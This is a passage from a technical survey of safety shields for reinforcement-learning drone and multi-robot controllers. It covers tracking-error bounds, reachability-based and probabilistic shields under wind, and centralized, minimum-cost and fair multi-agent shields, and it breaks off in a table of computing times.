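FaSTrack (short for "Fast and Safe Tracking") computes such a limit. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the method, and Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) extended it in a longer paper, also titled *FaSTrack*. The method uses two models. The planning model is a point that moves in a simple way, and the tracking model is a detailed description of the drone. The computation treats them as opponents in a chase. The point tries to get away, the wind helps it, and the drone follows as well as it can. For each relative state r (the position error together with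 the drone's own velocity, tilt and tilt rate), the computation finds

V(r) = the largest tracking error that will ever occur, starting from r

when both sides play as well as possible. If the drone starts in a state with V(r) ≤ c, it can keep V(r) ≤ c forever, and the largest position error among these states is the tracking-error bound. V also yields the controller that keeps the drone within the bound. Any other controller may fly the drone while the error is small, and this one takes over when the error approaches the bound.

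Chen and colleagues applied the method to a quadrotor model with ten state variables. The planned point moved at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis, wind added up to 0.1 m/s, and the drone could command tilts of up to 20 degrees. The bound on the error was about 0.9 m, and the error stayed below it in a simulation with the worst possible wind. Computing V on the largest grids took about 12 hours before the flight, while computing a command during the flight took about 5.5 milliseconds.

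FaSTrack is designed for path planners, but a waypoint shield can use the same margin. The engineer enlarges every obstacle by 0.9 m and then solves a safety game for the point alone, without attitude or rotation rate. With this method, the drone cannot use any gap narrower than 1.8 m, even before allowing for its own size, and it needs at least 200 seconds to fly a 100 m leg along one axis. The safety proof requires that the tracking controller can override the policy's low-level commands.

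The drone must be able to follow the planning model closely. *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments* (2018) pairs a six-state quadrotor near hover with a point that moves like a simple car. Chen and colleagues also tested a planning model that sets accelerations instead of velocities. The computation did not converge to a fixed bound on the tracking error, so they used a bound that grows with time over a 15-second horizon. Computing it took about 30 hours and 17 GB of memory. A growing bound suits a planner with a limited horizon, but a shield that must keep the drone safe indefinitely needs a fixed one. The bound was also cautious, since it was never smaller than 1.11 m, while the error in simulation stayed below 0.45 m.

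### What separate axes leave out

The 12-hour computation was feasible only because the model's ten state variables split into three independent groups. Each horizontal axis has four variables (position error, velocity, tilt and tilt rate), and the vertical axis has two. The largest grid had 61 × 61 × 41 × 41 points, or about 6.3 million. A single grid over all ten variables at the same resolution would have about 4 × 10¹⁷ points.

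The split relies on an approximation that is accurate near hover. In the ten-state model, a drone that tilts by θ accelerates sideways at g tan θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, whatever its thrust. In reality, the same rotors hold the drone up and push it sideways. If T is the thrust divided by the drone's mass, the accelerations are

sideways: T sin θ

upward: T cos θ − g

At a tilt of 20 degrees, the approximate model predicts 3.6 m/s² of sideways braking. If the drone has cut its thrust to half the hover value to descend, the actual braking is only 1.7 m/s², and stopping from 3 m/s takes 2.7 m instead of the predicted 1.3 m. A shield that treats the axes separately can therefore approve a descent and a sideways stop that the drone cannot perform at the same time.

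Tilt causes a similar conflict. If one shield allows 20 degrees of tilt along x and another allows 20 degrees along y, the two accelerations together require a tilt of about 27 degrees. An autopilot that caps total tilt at 20 degrees will deliver less acceleration than either shield was designed for. The engineer can avoid this by giving each horizontal axis a fixed share of the limit, but equal shares lengthen the braking distance along each axis by about 41 percent. Thrust can have a reserved range too. In their planar quadrotor test, Kochdumper and colleagues kept total thrust within roughly 9 percent of the hover value to separate thrust control from tilt control.

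Modeling each axis separately also limits which rules the shield can enforce. A rectangular keep-in fence splits into one interval per axis, so three small games can handle it. A keep-out zone around a building requires a condition that a shield using only one axis cannot check: the drone may be within the building's x-range or its y-range, but not both while at the building's height. FaSTrack avoids this problem because it splits only the tracking error, and the planner still handles obstacles in three dimensions.

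### Flatness, new coordinates and uneven grids

Differential flatness lets a shield drop attitude from the grid without assuming that the drone stays near hover. In the standard quadrotor model, the path of the drone's center and its yaw angle over time determine the rest of its state and its inputs. The acceleration fixes the thrust and tilt, the rate of change of acceleration fixes the rotation rates about the horizontal axes, and the next derivative fixes the torques. A shield can therefore work with smooth paths and convert the motor and tilt limits into limits on these derivatives. This rules out every maneuver outside the chosen family of paths. If acceleration is part of the game state, the grid has nine dimensions, so flatness alone does not make the grid small. Air resistance and wind also make these relationships inexact, so the shield still needs a tracking margin.

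State-space transformation changes the coordinates before gridding, and Corsi and colleagues mention it as a possible improvement to their own method. In the fence example, the winning region has a curved edge, which a rectangular grid can only approximate by steps. For a drone at distance d from the fence that approaches at speed v and can brake at rate b, a better coordinate is

e = d − v²/(2b)

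The coordinate e is the distance that would remain if the drone braked as hard as possible. The drone can stop in time exactly when e ≥ 0, so a single grid line separates safe states from unsafe ones. Full braking also leaves e unchanged, because the drone uses up distance as fast as its braking distance shrinks. However, someone has to find such a coordinate for each rule. The cells are also curved in the original coordinates, which makes it harder to compute where the drone can go from each cell.

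A third option is to use small cells only near the boundary of the safe region, where a coarse cell would mix safe and unsafe states. This works well when there are few dimensions. In a grid with ten intervals per value, the outer cells make up 36 percent of the total in two dimensions, 74 percent in six and 93 percent in twelve. If every value has limits that matter, almost the whole twelve-dimensional grid needs refining. Cells of different sizes also make the transitions harder to compute and look up.

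### Shields without a grid

Some shields, such as the control barrier functions in the previous section's F-16 tests, do not divide the state space into cells for a game. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that a suitable function is often hard to find, especially with moving obstacles, and that many of these functions exclude a large number of safe states. Their shield computes where the drone can go over a short horizon and changes the policy's action only as much as necessary.

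It represents the reachable states as a polynomial zonotope, a set built from a center point and several directions. With two control values, a small example is

x = c + g₁α₁ + g₂α₂ + g₃α₁α₂ + hβ

where c, g₁, g₂, g₃ and h are fixed vectors and the factors α₁, α₂ and β each range from −1 to 1. The product α₁α₂ lets the set curve, which a set built from single factors cannot do. The factors α₁ and α₂ stand for the action, while β covers wind and approximation errors. Choosing an action means fixing α₁ and α₂, and what remains is the set of places where that action could take the drone.

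The shield then works in three steps:

1. It computes the reachable set for all possible actions over the horizon.
2. Wherever this set overlaps an obstacle, it derives inequalities for α₁ and α₂ that rule out the overlap for every value of β.
3. If the policy's action violates an inequality, a solver finds the closest action that satisfies them all.

In one of the paper's examples, the policy proposes an action with factors (0.3, 0), and the solver changes it to (0.04, 0.2). The reachable sets cover whole intervals of time, so the shield also detects collisions that occur between sample times.

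Kochdumper and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The policy had to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden area. The shield planned 0.5 seconds ahead and replanned every 0.02 seconds. The team trained one policy without any safety information, one with a penalty for violations, and one with the shield. In the final flights, the unshielded policy and the penalized one both entered the forbidden area. The policy trained with the shield stayed out, and so did the policy trained without safety information once the shield was added. Of these two, the policy trained with the shield flew more smoothly. It was also the only policy that never entered the forbidden area during training, and it finished learning after 400,000 steps, while the penalized policy needed 2 million.

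Finding a safe action took 0.004 seconds on average, well within the 0.02 seconds between plans. This was mainly because the safe region was convex, meaning a straight line between any two safe points stays inside it. To avoid a rectangular obstacle, a drone must be beyond at least one of its four sides, and the solver has to choose which. Three such obstacles give 64 combinations, and the general problem is NP-hard. With a convex, straight-edged region, the drone must stay inside every edge at once, so the solver had no such choice to make and needed no yes-or-no variables. For the racecar, which had to steer around obstacles, the same step took 0.14 seconds on the car's own computer, even with a simplified version of the problem.

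The method scales better with the number of state variables than a grid does. Reachability computation time grows with the fifth power of that number, and some of the computation can be done before the flight. For the planar quadrotor, the researchers computed 256 reachable sets in advance.

However, the basic shield guarantees safety only up to its horizon, whereas a winning region covers all future steps. A drone that approaches a wall at 3 m/s and brakes at 3.6 m/s² needs 0.83 seconds to stop, so checking only the next 0.5 seconds can fail in the same way as the short look-ahead in the fence example. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest adding a fail-safe planner or requiring every plan to end at a standstill in a safe place. Their three-dimensional quadrotor test does the latter, with plans that describe the motion along each axis as a polynomial in time and stop the drone within 3 seconds.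 On 100 tunnels with random obstacles, the shield changed the policy's action in 5,078 of 5,760 steps (88 percent). The average change was 1.13 m/s, compared with 1.22 m/s for an earlier shield that searched for safe actions at random.

Logic-based shields can also work with continuous values. Ordinary LTL has only true-or-false propositions, but rules in LTL modulo theories can also compare real numbers, as in "the distance to the obstacle is above 0.3". Algorithms can compute shields for several classes of such rules without a grid. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) tested these shields on five trained policies that steer a particle around obstacles in the plane. Without a shield, 0.21 to 0.62 percent of runs ended in a collision, and with the shield none did. The shield replaced only 5 to 11 percent of the actions, but checking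 every action made the controller 31 to 40 times slower.

To reduce this overhead, the team looked for parts of the input space where the policy needs no shield. A sampling program proposes regions where the policy appears safe, and a formal verifier proves or rejects each one. The shield runs only outside the proven regions. The proofs apply to one network, so any further training invalidates them, and the method reduces overhead only after learning is finished. The study covers particles and a ground robot, so the approach has not yet been tested with a quadrotor's momentum. Many rules of this kind check one step at a time, and for a drone that needs several steps to stop, such a rule would have to include the braking distance explicitly.

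## Shields under wind and random disturbance

The safety games described so far treat wind as an opponent with limited force, so the shield must leave room for the worst push at every step. The alternative is to model wind as a random process. A long run of strong pushes in one direction is then unlikely, so the drone can fly closer to obstacles, but the shield only guarantees that it stays safe with some probability.

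Suppose wind shifts a drone sideways by up to 0.6 m per step and the drone does not correct for it. An opponent controlling the wind can move the drone 15 m in 25 steps by always pushing it the full 0.6 m in the same direction. If each shift is instead a random number between −0.6 and 0.6 m, independent of the others, the drone is more than 5.2 m off course after 25 steps in fewer than 3 flights out of 1,000.

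A probabilistic model can also rank actions that a game treats as equally unsafe. In the delivery-drone grid from the first section, the game treats moving east or north from cell 4A as unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also models the grid as an MDP, in which moving east always causes a crash, while moving north causes one only if the wind displaces the drone. If that happens with probability 0.05, north is the better choice.

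### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, construct a shield from such probabilities. The random element in their tests is the movement of ghosts in the game Pac-Man and of forklifts in a warehouse, but the same steps work for wind:

1. Count how the environment behaves. The team recorded how often each opponent made each move, given roughly where the controlled agent was, and turned the counts into probabilities.
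2. Build an MDP that contains only what matters for safety. Leaving out the rewards reduced one Pac-Man maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹².
3. For each state s and action a, compute val(s, a), the probability of a violation within the next h steps if the agent takes a now and the safest available actions afterward.
4. Find the lowest of these values in each state, optval(s), and compare every action with it.

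The shield's rule is

allowed(s) = { a : δ · val(s, a) ≤ optval(s) }

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

Suppose a drone is beside a building, with a 5 percent chance that a gust displaces it during its next move. Each of its three actions leads to a cell with no remaining risk unless a gust hits, in which case the remaining risk depends on the action.

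| Action | Risk after a gust | val | δ = 1 | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0.2 | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| North | 0.4 | 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| East | 1 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | blocked | blocked | allowed |

The safest action has a risk of 0.01, so δ = 0.4 allows risks up to 0.01/0.4 = 0.025.

Because the rule compares ratios, it allows more risk in dangerous places than in safe ones. If west carried no risk, the shield would block an action with a one-in-a-million risk for any δ above 0. If the safest action had a risk of 0.5, δ = 0.4 would allow even an action that was certain to cause a crash. The rule's advantage is that it always leaves at least one action available.

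An absolute threshold ε allows an action if its risk is at most ε. This avoids the problem with ratios but can block every action. In the example, ε = 0.03 allows west and north, while ε = 0.005 allows no action, so the shield needs a fallback.

Könighofer and colleagues tested absolute thresholds on a grid where the wind had a 5 percent chance of displacing the drone at each step. The shield looked 20 steps ahead. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, a narrow passage close to a building. With a threshold of ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther away from them. With ε = 0, it flew all the way around the buildings. The drone learned faster and received higher rewards with either nonzero threshold than with ε = 0 or no shield.

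Jansen's group looked only 10 steps ahead in their tests. Over unlimited time, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, and errors in the estimated probabilities accumulate as the horizon grows. However, a short horizon misses dangers that develop slowly. The shield raised the share of Pac-Man games won during training from 4 to 84 percent against one ghost, but only from 1 to 7 percent against three, because 10 steps were too few to avoid being surrounded.

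### Risk over a whole mission

A small risk at every step adds up. If each step carries an independent risk of 0.001, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

At ten decisions per second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. Keeping the total risk over those steps below 1 percent would require a risk of about 0.00001 per step.

Extending the horizon to the whole mission does not solve this, because val is calculated as if the policy will take the safest actions from then on. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a four-step mission whose probability of failure must not exceed 0.1. Action A is safe, but taking the risky action B more than once would exceed the limit. At every step, the shield calculates that taking B now and only A afterwards would meet the limit, so it allows B. The policy can therefore take B four times. If each B carries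 a 10 percent risk, the mission fails with probability 0.34.

The shield could instead count the risks the drone has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues prefer not to, because such a shield is hard to compute and blocks actions over dangers the drone has already survived. But if the shield ignores past risks, the threshold does not limit the risk of the whole mission.

A shield can be ineffective if its horizon is too short. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tested several horizons on a problem in which the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other is dangerous but gives a higher reward. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1 percent of episodes were unsafe, as many as without a shield. With horizons of 100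 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) study shields that limit the risk of a whole mission. They prove that such a shield cannot, in general, allow every policy that meets the limit. A version of their example with smaller numbers shows why. Wind carries a drone into the left or the right street with equal probability, and each street has a shortcut with a 10 percent crash risk. The mission limit is 5 percent. A policy that uses only one of the shortcuts has a 5 percent risk and meets the limit, but a policy that uses both has a 10 percent risk. When the drone is in one street, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. It must therefore block at least one shortcut, which also blocks the policy that uses only that shortcut, even though that policy meets the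 limit.

Heck's group propose several designs. The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the risk that the policy has added. Each choice adds

(probability of reaching this point) × (risk of the chosen action − risk of the safest action)

When the next choice would push the total past the allowance, the shield permits only the safest actions. The total covers only the path the drone took. In the example, each shortcut adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the shield allows both and the mission risk is 10 percent.

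Dropping the first factor restores the guarantee. A policy's crash probability equals that of the safest policy plus the average added risk over all flights. If no flight can add more than 5 percentage points, the average added risk is at most 5 points. The shield still needs to store only one number, and it now blocks both shortcuts.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the policy would have chosen the worst possible actions on every path the drone did not take. It stays within the mission limit, but in the tests it was no more permissive than a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

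Constructed shields are less restrictive. They begin by allowing only the safest actions, then add choices from a flight log one at a time. After each addition, a program computes the highest risk that any allowed policy could have, and undoes the addition if that risk exceeds the limit. In the example, the shield accepts whichever shortcut comes first in the log and rejects the other. The log can keep growing during use, but the shield may change only between flights, because Heck and colleagues prove that updating it at every step can allow unsafe policies.

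A constructed shield must store the histories that lead to its allowed choices. In the tests, this took up to about 430 MB, while a running total took at most about 10 MB. The shield still checked at least 700 choices per second. Storing one entry per state instead of per history saved memory but often made the shield more restrictive.

On a small delivery grid with obstacles and other drones, a policy trained only for reward crashed with probability 0.24, above the mission limit of 0.2. A shield that permits no avoidable risk allowed 21 percent of the policy's choices. A shield built from a log allowed 66 percent and lowered the crash probability to 0.2. A variant of Jansen's rule that compares differences instead of ratios allowed every choice and so exceeded the limit. On a larger grid, the same variant stayed within the limit and allowed 92 percent of choices, compared with 74 percent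 for the shield built from a log. However, its design does not ensure that it will stay within the limit elsewhere.

### Estimating the wind from samples

All of these calculations need transition probabilities, and for wind those have to come from measurements or a simulator. The simplest estimate is a fraction. If 5 of 100 recorded gusts would have carried the drone into the next cell, the estimate is 0.05. The true value could be much higher, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for N independent samples:

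ε = √( ln(2/β) / (2N) )

The true value is within ε of the measured fraction with probability at least 1 − β. For β = 0.01, ε is 0.16 with 100 samples and 0.03 with 3,200.

An interval Markov decision process (iMDP) gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. A robust calculation then assumes the worst probabilities within these ranges. This is again a worst-case model of the wind, but the worst case applies only to how likely each push is.

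Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, built such a model for a simulated drone that had to reach a goal within 64 steps without hitting an obstacle. The drone's state has six values, three for position and three for velocity, which they divided into 25,515 regions. Each action aims at the center of one region. It is available only where the drone could reach that center exactly in still air from every point of its current region. After the action, the drone's state is therefore

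target point + disturbance

wherever in the region it started. One set of disturbance samples, shifted to each target point, thus gives the ranges for the whole model.

The disturbances came from the Dryden model, a standard description of turbulence. The program started with 25 samples and repeatedly doubled the number, up to 12,800. With 3,200 or more samples, it could guarantee a success probability of at least 0.75. The models had 9 to 24 million transitions, and each took between 1 and 8 minutes to compute and solve. The resulting controller took a short, narrow route in light turbulence and a longer, safer one in strong turbulence.

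Badings and colleagues also built plain MDPs that treated the measured fractions as exact. They simulated each controller from both kinds of model 10,000 times. Controllers from the plain MDPs succeeded much less often than the models predicted. One likely reason is that the optimization favors actions that happen to look safer in the samples than they are. The success rates guaranteed by the iMDPs were never higher than the simulated rates, but they can be considerably lower. In a satellite-docking problem, the same method guaranteed a success probability of 0.56, and the simulated rate was 0.74.

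The model can miss rare gusts because it sets the probability of reaching a region to zero if no sample lands there. A gust that occurs once in 10,000 steps has a 73 percent chance of being absent from 3,200 samples.

The method produces a complete controller, but a shield can use the same kind of model. In an example from Brorholt's group, an action's risk is between 10 and 30 percent, and the limit is 20 percent. A robust shield blocks the action, and an optimistic one allows it.

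Their 2026 study estimates the probabilities while the policy is still learning. The program is given the states that can follow each action, but not their probabilities. After every 1,000 training episodes, it updates the probability ranges from the recorded transitions and computes a new shield. The shield allows actions with a risk of at most 5 percent over the next 100 steps. If no action meets this limit, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. Training is not fully shielded, because in 5 percent of steps the agent tries a random action even if the shield would block it. Otherwise, the program could learn little about blocked actions.

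In a test where the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy failed in 99.2 percent of episodes without a shield and 3.9 percent with the adaptive shield. In the test closest to aviation, which had 1,665 states, an aircraft had to keep its vertical distance from another plane. With the shield, 8.3 percent of episodes were still unsafe. This rose to 12.9 percent when the shield was updated every 250 episodes and fell to 7.0 percent when it was updated every 2,000. States that the agent visits often get narrower ranges, which makes them look safer than unexplored states, so the shield can keep the agent on the first tolerable route it finds.

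Some methods handle random disturbances without a finite model. In *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning* (2024), Safaoui, Vinod and colleagues first train a policy to propose routes that reach the target but may cause collisions. An optimizer then adjusts each route so that the drone avoids obstacles and other drones with high probability, despite uncertain motion and sensing. They tested the method in simulations and experiments.

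### Persistent gusts and rotor wash

The guarantee from Badings and colleagues assumes that disturbances are independent across steps and follow the same distribution, but real gusts can last for many control steps. If the first random shift in the opening example repeats for all 25 steps, the drone drifts more than 5.2 m in 65 percent of flights, compared with fewer than 0.3 percent when the shifts are independent. The model's per-step probabilities would still look correct because the distribution of shifts at each step is unchanged.

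Persistence also means that a flight log contains less information than its number of samples suggests. At ten samples per second, 3,200 consecutive samples cover a little over five minutes. If a gust lasts two seconds, that period includes only about 160 separate gusts. The Hoeffding margin is 0.13 for 160 independent samples, compared with 0.03 for 3,200.

One remedy is to include the wind in the state, so that a gust at one step makes a gust at the next more likely. With nine wind states (calm and eight directions), Badings's 25,515 regions would become 229,635. The drone would also have to measure the wind. If it cannot, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, for which computing policies is hard or even undecidable. Another option, which takes less computation, is to assume the worst case within a bound for the steady part of the wind and treat only the rapid fluctuations as random.

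Changing weather violates the assumption of a fixed distribution. The method can handle a distribution that changes from step to step if each step has its own samples, so 64 steps require 64 times as many samples. This helps only when the engineer knows in advance how the wind will change.

Rotor wash, the stream of air that a drone pushes downward, disturbs any drone below for as long as it stays there. Samples from solo flights do not include this disturbance, and the turbulence test involved only one drone. Because the disturbance depends on where the drones are, an engineer who wanted to model it as random would need separate samples for each relative position of the two drones. A simpler solution is a separation rule that keeps each drone out of the column of air beneath the others, but a shield can enforce this rule only if it has the other drones' positions.

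## One central shield for the whole team

A centralized shield is a single program that receives the joint state (including the positions of all the robots) and the joint action. It either passes the joint action on or replaces it with a safe one.

A central shield can allow more actions because it judges the whole team's actions together. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two robots each choose 0 or 1 and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. The robots could be two drones on either side of a narrow doorway, where 0 means "wait" and 1 means "fly through". A centralized shield allows the other three pairs, so one drone can fly through while the other waits. If a shield had to judge each drone's action without knowing the other's, it could never allow 1, because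 the other drone might also choose 1, and both drones would wait forever.

### How the shield works

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues adapted the shields of Alshiekh's group to teams. The construction is the same as for one robot, except that the team responds to each observation with a joint action. The designer chooses a function that reduces the joint state to the observations needed to check the rule.

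ElSayed-Aly's group suggest building the environment model for a search-and-rescue team from low-resolution satellite images. This model is too coarse for planning routes, so the robots still have to learn about the terrain.

The resulting post-shield corrects an unsafe joint action by changing as few robots' actions as possible. It also penalizes each robot whose action it changed, so that the policies learn to avoid unsafe choices.

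### Two robots in a corridor

The blue and orange robots from the first section share a corridor of six cells. Each can move left, move right or stay. The shield observes only the distance d, which is blue's cell number minus orange's. When blue is directly to the left of orange, d = −1. Observing d instead of the two positions reduces 36 pairs of positions to 11 distances. In a corridor of 100 cells, it would reduce 10,000 pairs to 199 distances.

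With blue's action written first, the rule is

G ¬( d = 0

∨ ( d = −1 ∧ ( (stay, left) ∨ (right, left) ∨ (right, stay) ) )

∨ ( d = 1 ∧ ( (stay, right) ∨ (left, right) ∨ (left, stay) ) ) )

At d = −1, the rule forbids three of the nine joint actions. Two of them lead to d = 0, so the game would block them even if the formula did not list them. The formula must list the third, (right, left), in which the robots swap places. A swap changes d from −1 to 1, so the robots collide between two observations without d ever being 0.

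Solving the game also reveals a danger that the formula does not list. At d = −2, the joint action (right, left) would put both robots in the cell between them, so the shield blocks it.

If blue stays and orange moves left at d = −1, the shield changes the joint action to (stay, stay) and gives orange a penalty of 1.

However, the distance does not determine where the corridor ends. Suppose blue is in cell 1, orange is in cell 2, and both try to move left. The wall stops blue, and orange runs into it. To cover this case, the model has to include a collision as a possible result of (left, left) at d = −1. The shield then also blocks (left, left) in the middle of the corridor, where it is safe. A shield that observes both positions avoids this restriction, but its game is larger.

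### How the game grows with the team

If n robots move on a grid of 25 cells and each robot has five actions, the team has 25ⁿ joint positions and 5ⁿ joint actions. The shield therefore has to check 125ⁿ combinations.

| Robots | Joint positions | Joint actions | Combinations | Time at a million checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 625 | 25 | 15,625 | 0.02 seconds |
| 3 | 15,625 | 125 | about 2 million | 2 seconds |
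| 4 | 390,625 | 625 | about 244 million | 4 minutes |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 390,625 | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1,900 years |

For eight robots, storing one bit per combination would take about 7.5 petabytes. The difficulty is the size of the game graph. A faster algorithm would not help much, because the solving time is already linear in that size.

These figures are also optimistic because they leave out the memory states of the rule, the different outcomes that wind can cause, and the robots' speeds. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to compute a centralized shield for two controlled cars that follow a third. The state consists of three speeds and two gaps, and each gap has to stay between 0 and 200 m. They stopped the computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 percent complete. Limiting the gaps to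 50 m reduced the state space to roughly a sixteenth, and the computation then took 78 minutes. Computing separate shields for the two cars took 3 seconds on the same reduced problem.

### What symbolic methods and symmetry can save

Symbolic methods represent sets of states without listing each state. They often use binary decision diagrams, which describe a set as a network of yes-or-no questions. A set such as "robot 1 is in the left half of the grid" takes only a few questions to describe, however many other robots there are.

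Collision rules are harder to compress because they involve every pair of robots. A diagram that tests the robots' positions one at a time has to record which cells are already taken. Before the last robot, there are 2,300 possible sets of taken cells with four robots and 480,700 with eight. That is far fewer than the 1.5 × 10¹¹ joint positions, but the number still grows quickly. The diagrams can also become much larger during the fixed-point computation.

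Symmetry helps when the robots are identical and the rule treats them alike. The shield then has to track which cells are occupied, but not by which robot. For eight robots, this reduces the 6 × 10¹⁶ combinations to about 1.8 × 10¹², and the 1,900 years in the table to about three weeks. The reduction is at most a factor of n!, the number of ways to reorder the robots, and it shrinks if the robots have different battery levels or one of them has priority.

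Nilsson and Ozay (2017), in *Control Synthesis for Permutation-Symmetric High-Dimensional Systems With Counting Constraints*, show that symmetry can make some very large control problems solvable. Their motivating example is a large group of air conditioners and similar devices. Each must keep its temperature within a range, and the number switched on at once must stay within limits. Their program tracks only how many devices are in each small temperature interval, not which ones. It handled a system with 10,000 state variables.

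"At most one robot per cell" is also a limit on a count, but the method computes a schedule for one given starting arrangement, not a shield, which has to respond to whatever the policies choose. The survey *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes a related approach that avoids listing every joint state by modeling identical robots as a Petri net, in which tokens move between places. A shield would still need to determine which arrangements of tokens are safe.

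### Collisions with and without the shield

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested their shield on four grid maps, each with two robots that had to reach their targets without colliding. The robots used CQ-learning, an algorithm in which each robot acts independently until it detects a conflict with another. After 1,000 training episodes, the unshielded robots still collided on every map, averaging between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions. With the centralized shield, the robots had no collisions on any map and earned more reward on three of the four.

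The evaluation kept a 5 percent exploration rate, so random moves may have caused some of the unshielded robots' collisions. The shielded robots had no collisions, as the theory predicts when the model fits the simulated world. This result shows that the software works, but not how the shield would handle wind or inaccurate positions.

Without shields, the choice of learning algorithm made a large difference. Robots that learned entirely independently averaged between 11.6 and 72.6 collisions on three of the maps but had none on the fourth. Raising the collision penalty did not reliably prevent collisions, and on two maps it led these robots to stop heading for their targets.

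The group could not compute a centralized shield for more than two robots on these maps, so they gave each region of the map its own shield instead.

### Which robot to correct

The shield often has several safe corrections available. Suppose blue is in cell 3 of the corridor, orange is in cell 4, and they try to swap places. The shield observes both positions and could send both robots left, send both right, hold both still, or move them apart.

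*Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems* (Bharadwaj, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) uses a cost function to choose between such corrections. The Boolean cost is 1 for any correction. The counting cost is the number of robots whose actions change. Designers can also assign a higher weight to changing some robots' actions. In this table, the cost is 3 for changing blue's action and 1 for changing orange's.

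| Correction of (right, left) | Robots changed | Boolean cost | Counting cost | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (left, left) | blue | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (right, right) | orange | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (stay, stay) | both | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| (left, right) | both | 1 | 2 | 4 |

ElSayed-Aly's shield minimizes the number of changes at each step, so it would choose one of the first two corrections. A minimum-cost shield minimizes the worst-case total cost until it can stop intervening. The designer sets a bound b on how many unsafe joint actions the team will choose in a row.

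This can change the best choice. Suppose b = 3 and the robots keep trying to swap. Correcting one robot at a time leaves them next to each other, so the shield must intervene three times, for a total counting cost of 3. Moving them apart adds 2 at once but puts them in cells 2 and 5, where no joint action can cause an immediate collision. The shield can then stop intervening, so the total stays at 2. With b = 1, correcting one robot has the lower counting cost.

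To compute such a shield, the program first solves a safety game that also forbids changing any safe joint action. The solution contains every correction that obeys the rule. The program then adds a counter for consecutive unsafe joint actions and looks for the corrections with the lowest worst-case total. The bound b affects only this total. If the team makes more than b errors in a row, the shield still enforces the rule, but its corrections may no longer minimize the total. The program minimizes the total only over the current run of corrections, so a correction that adds little now may lead to more corrections later.

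Bharadwaj and colleagues treat an unsafe joint action as a real design error, which can easily arise when engineers develop each robot separately. Their shields do not try to guess which action was intended, unlike the shields Humphrey and colleagues designed for the surveillance aircraft.

### Fair shields

A minimum-cost shield may always correct the same robot. With the weights in the table, it would correct orange every time, and orange might never reach its target. A fair shield, which is defined using minimal correcting sets, prevents this. A minimal correcting set is a set of robots whose actions can be changed to make the joint action safe, when changing the actions of only some of them cannot. For the attempted swap, the minimal correcting sets are {blue} and {orange}.

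A shield can sometimes correct an unsafe joint action either with or without changing a particular robot's action. The shield is fair if, for every robot for which this happens infinitely often, it leaves that robot's action unchanged on infinitely many of those occasions. This guarantee is weak, because a fair shield could still correct the orange robot a thousand times for each time it corrects the blue one.

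Fairness also makes the game larger. The program adds two yes-or-no values per robot, which record whether the shield had a choice about correcting that robot and whether it did correct it. For n robots, this multiplies the number of states by up to 4ⁿ, which is 64 for three robots and 65,536 for eight. Bharadwaj's group describe how to compute fair shields, but their experiments cover only minimum-cost ones.

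*Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) gives a firmer guarantee by rotating priorities among the robots. The shield does not correct the robot with the highest priority. With n robots and a look-ahead of ℓ steps, every robot gets the highest priority within (n − 1)nℓ steps, which is 60 steps for four robots and a look-ahead of five.

### Drones in a warehouse

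Bharadwaj and colleagues first tested minimum-cost shields on a grid with two robots and one charging station. The robots may not share a cell, and neither may enter the station immediately after the other leaves. Corrections to robot 1 were assigned a higher cost. In one run, robot 2 tried to enter the station while robot 1 was there. The shield first held robot 2 back, then sent robot 1 out and made robot 2 wait one more step. It probably moved robot 1 despite the higher cost because it could not otherwise stop correcting robot 2.

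Their main case study is a warehouse with three drones, two rows of shelves, a drop-off point and a charging station. Each row has 12 pick-up points. A human operator or a program assigns tasks to the drones, and the shield replaces unsafe assignments before the drones start to move. Each drone chooses from 17 precomputed trajectories. The shield enforces four rules:

- The chosen trajectories must not bring two drones closer together than a set distance.
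- Only one drone at a time may enter a row of shelves.
- Only one drone at a time may use the charging station or the drop-off point.
- No drone may run out of power away from the charging station.

The designers set a higher penalty for correcting the orange drone than for correcting either of the other two. The table shows how long the shields took to compute.

| Case | Bound b | Reachable game states | Total computing time |
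|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, two robots | 2 | 887 | 5 minutes |
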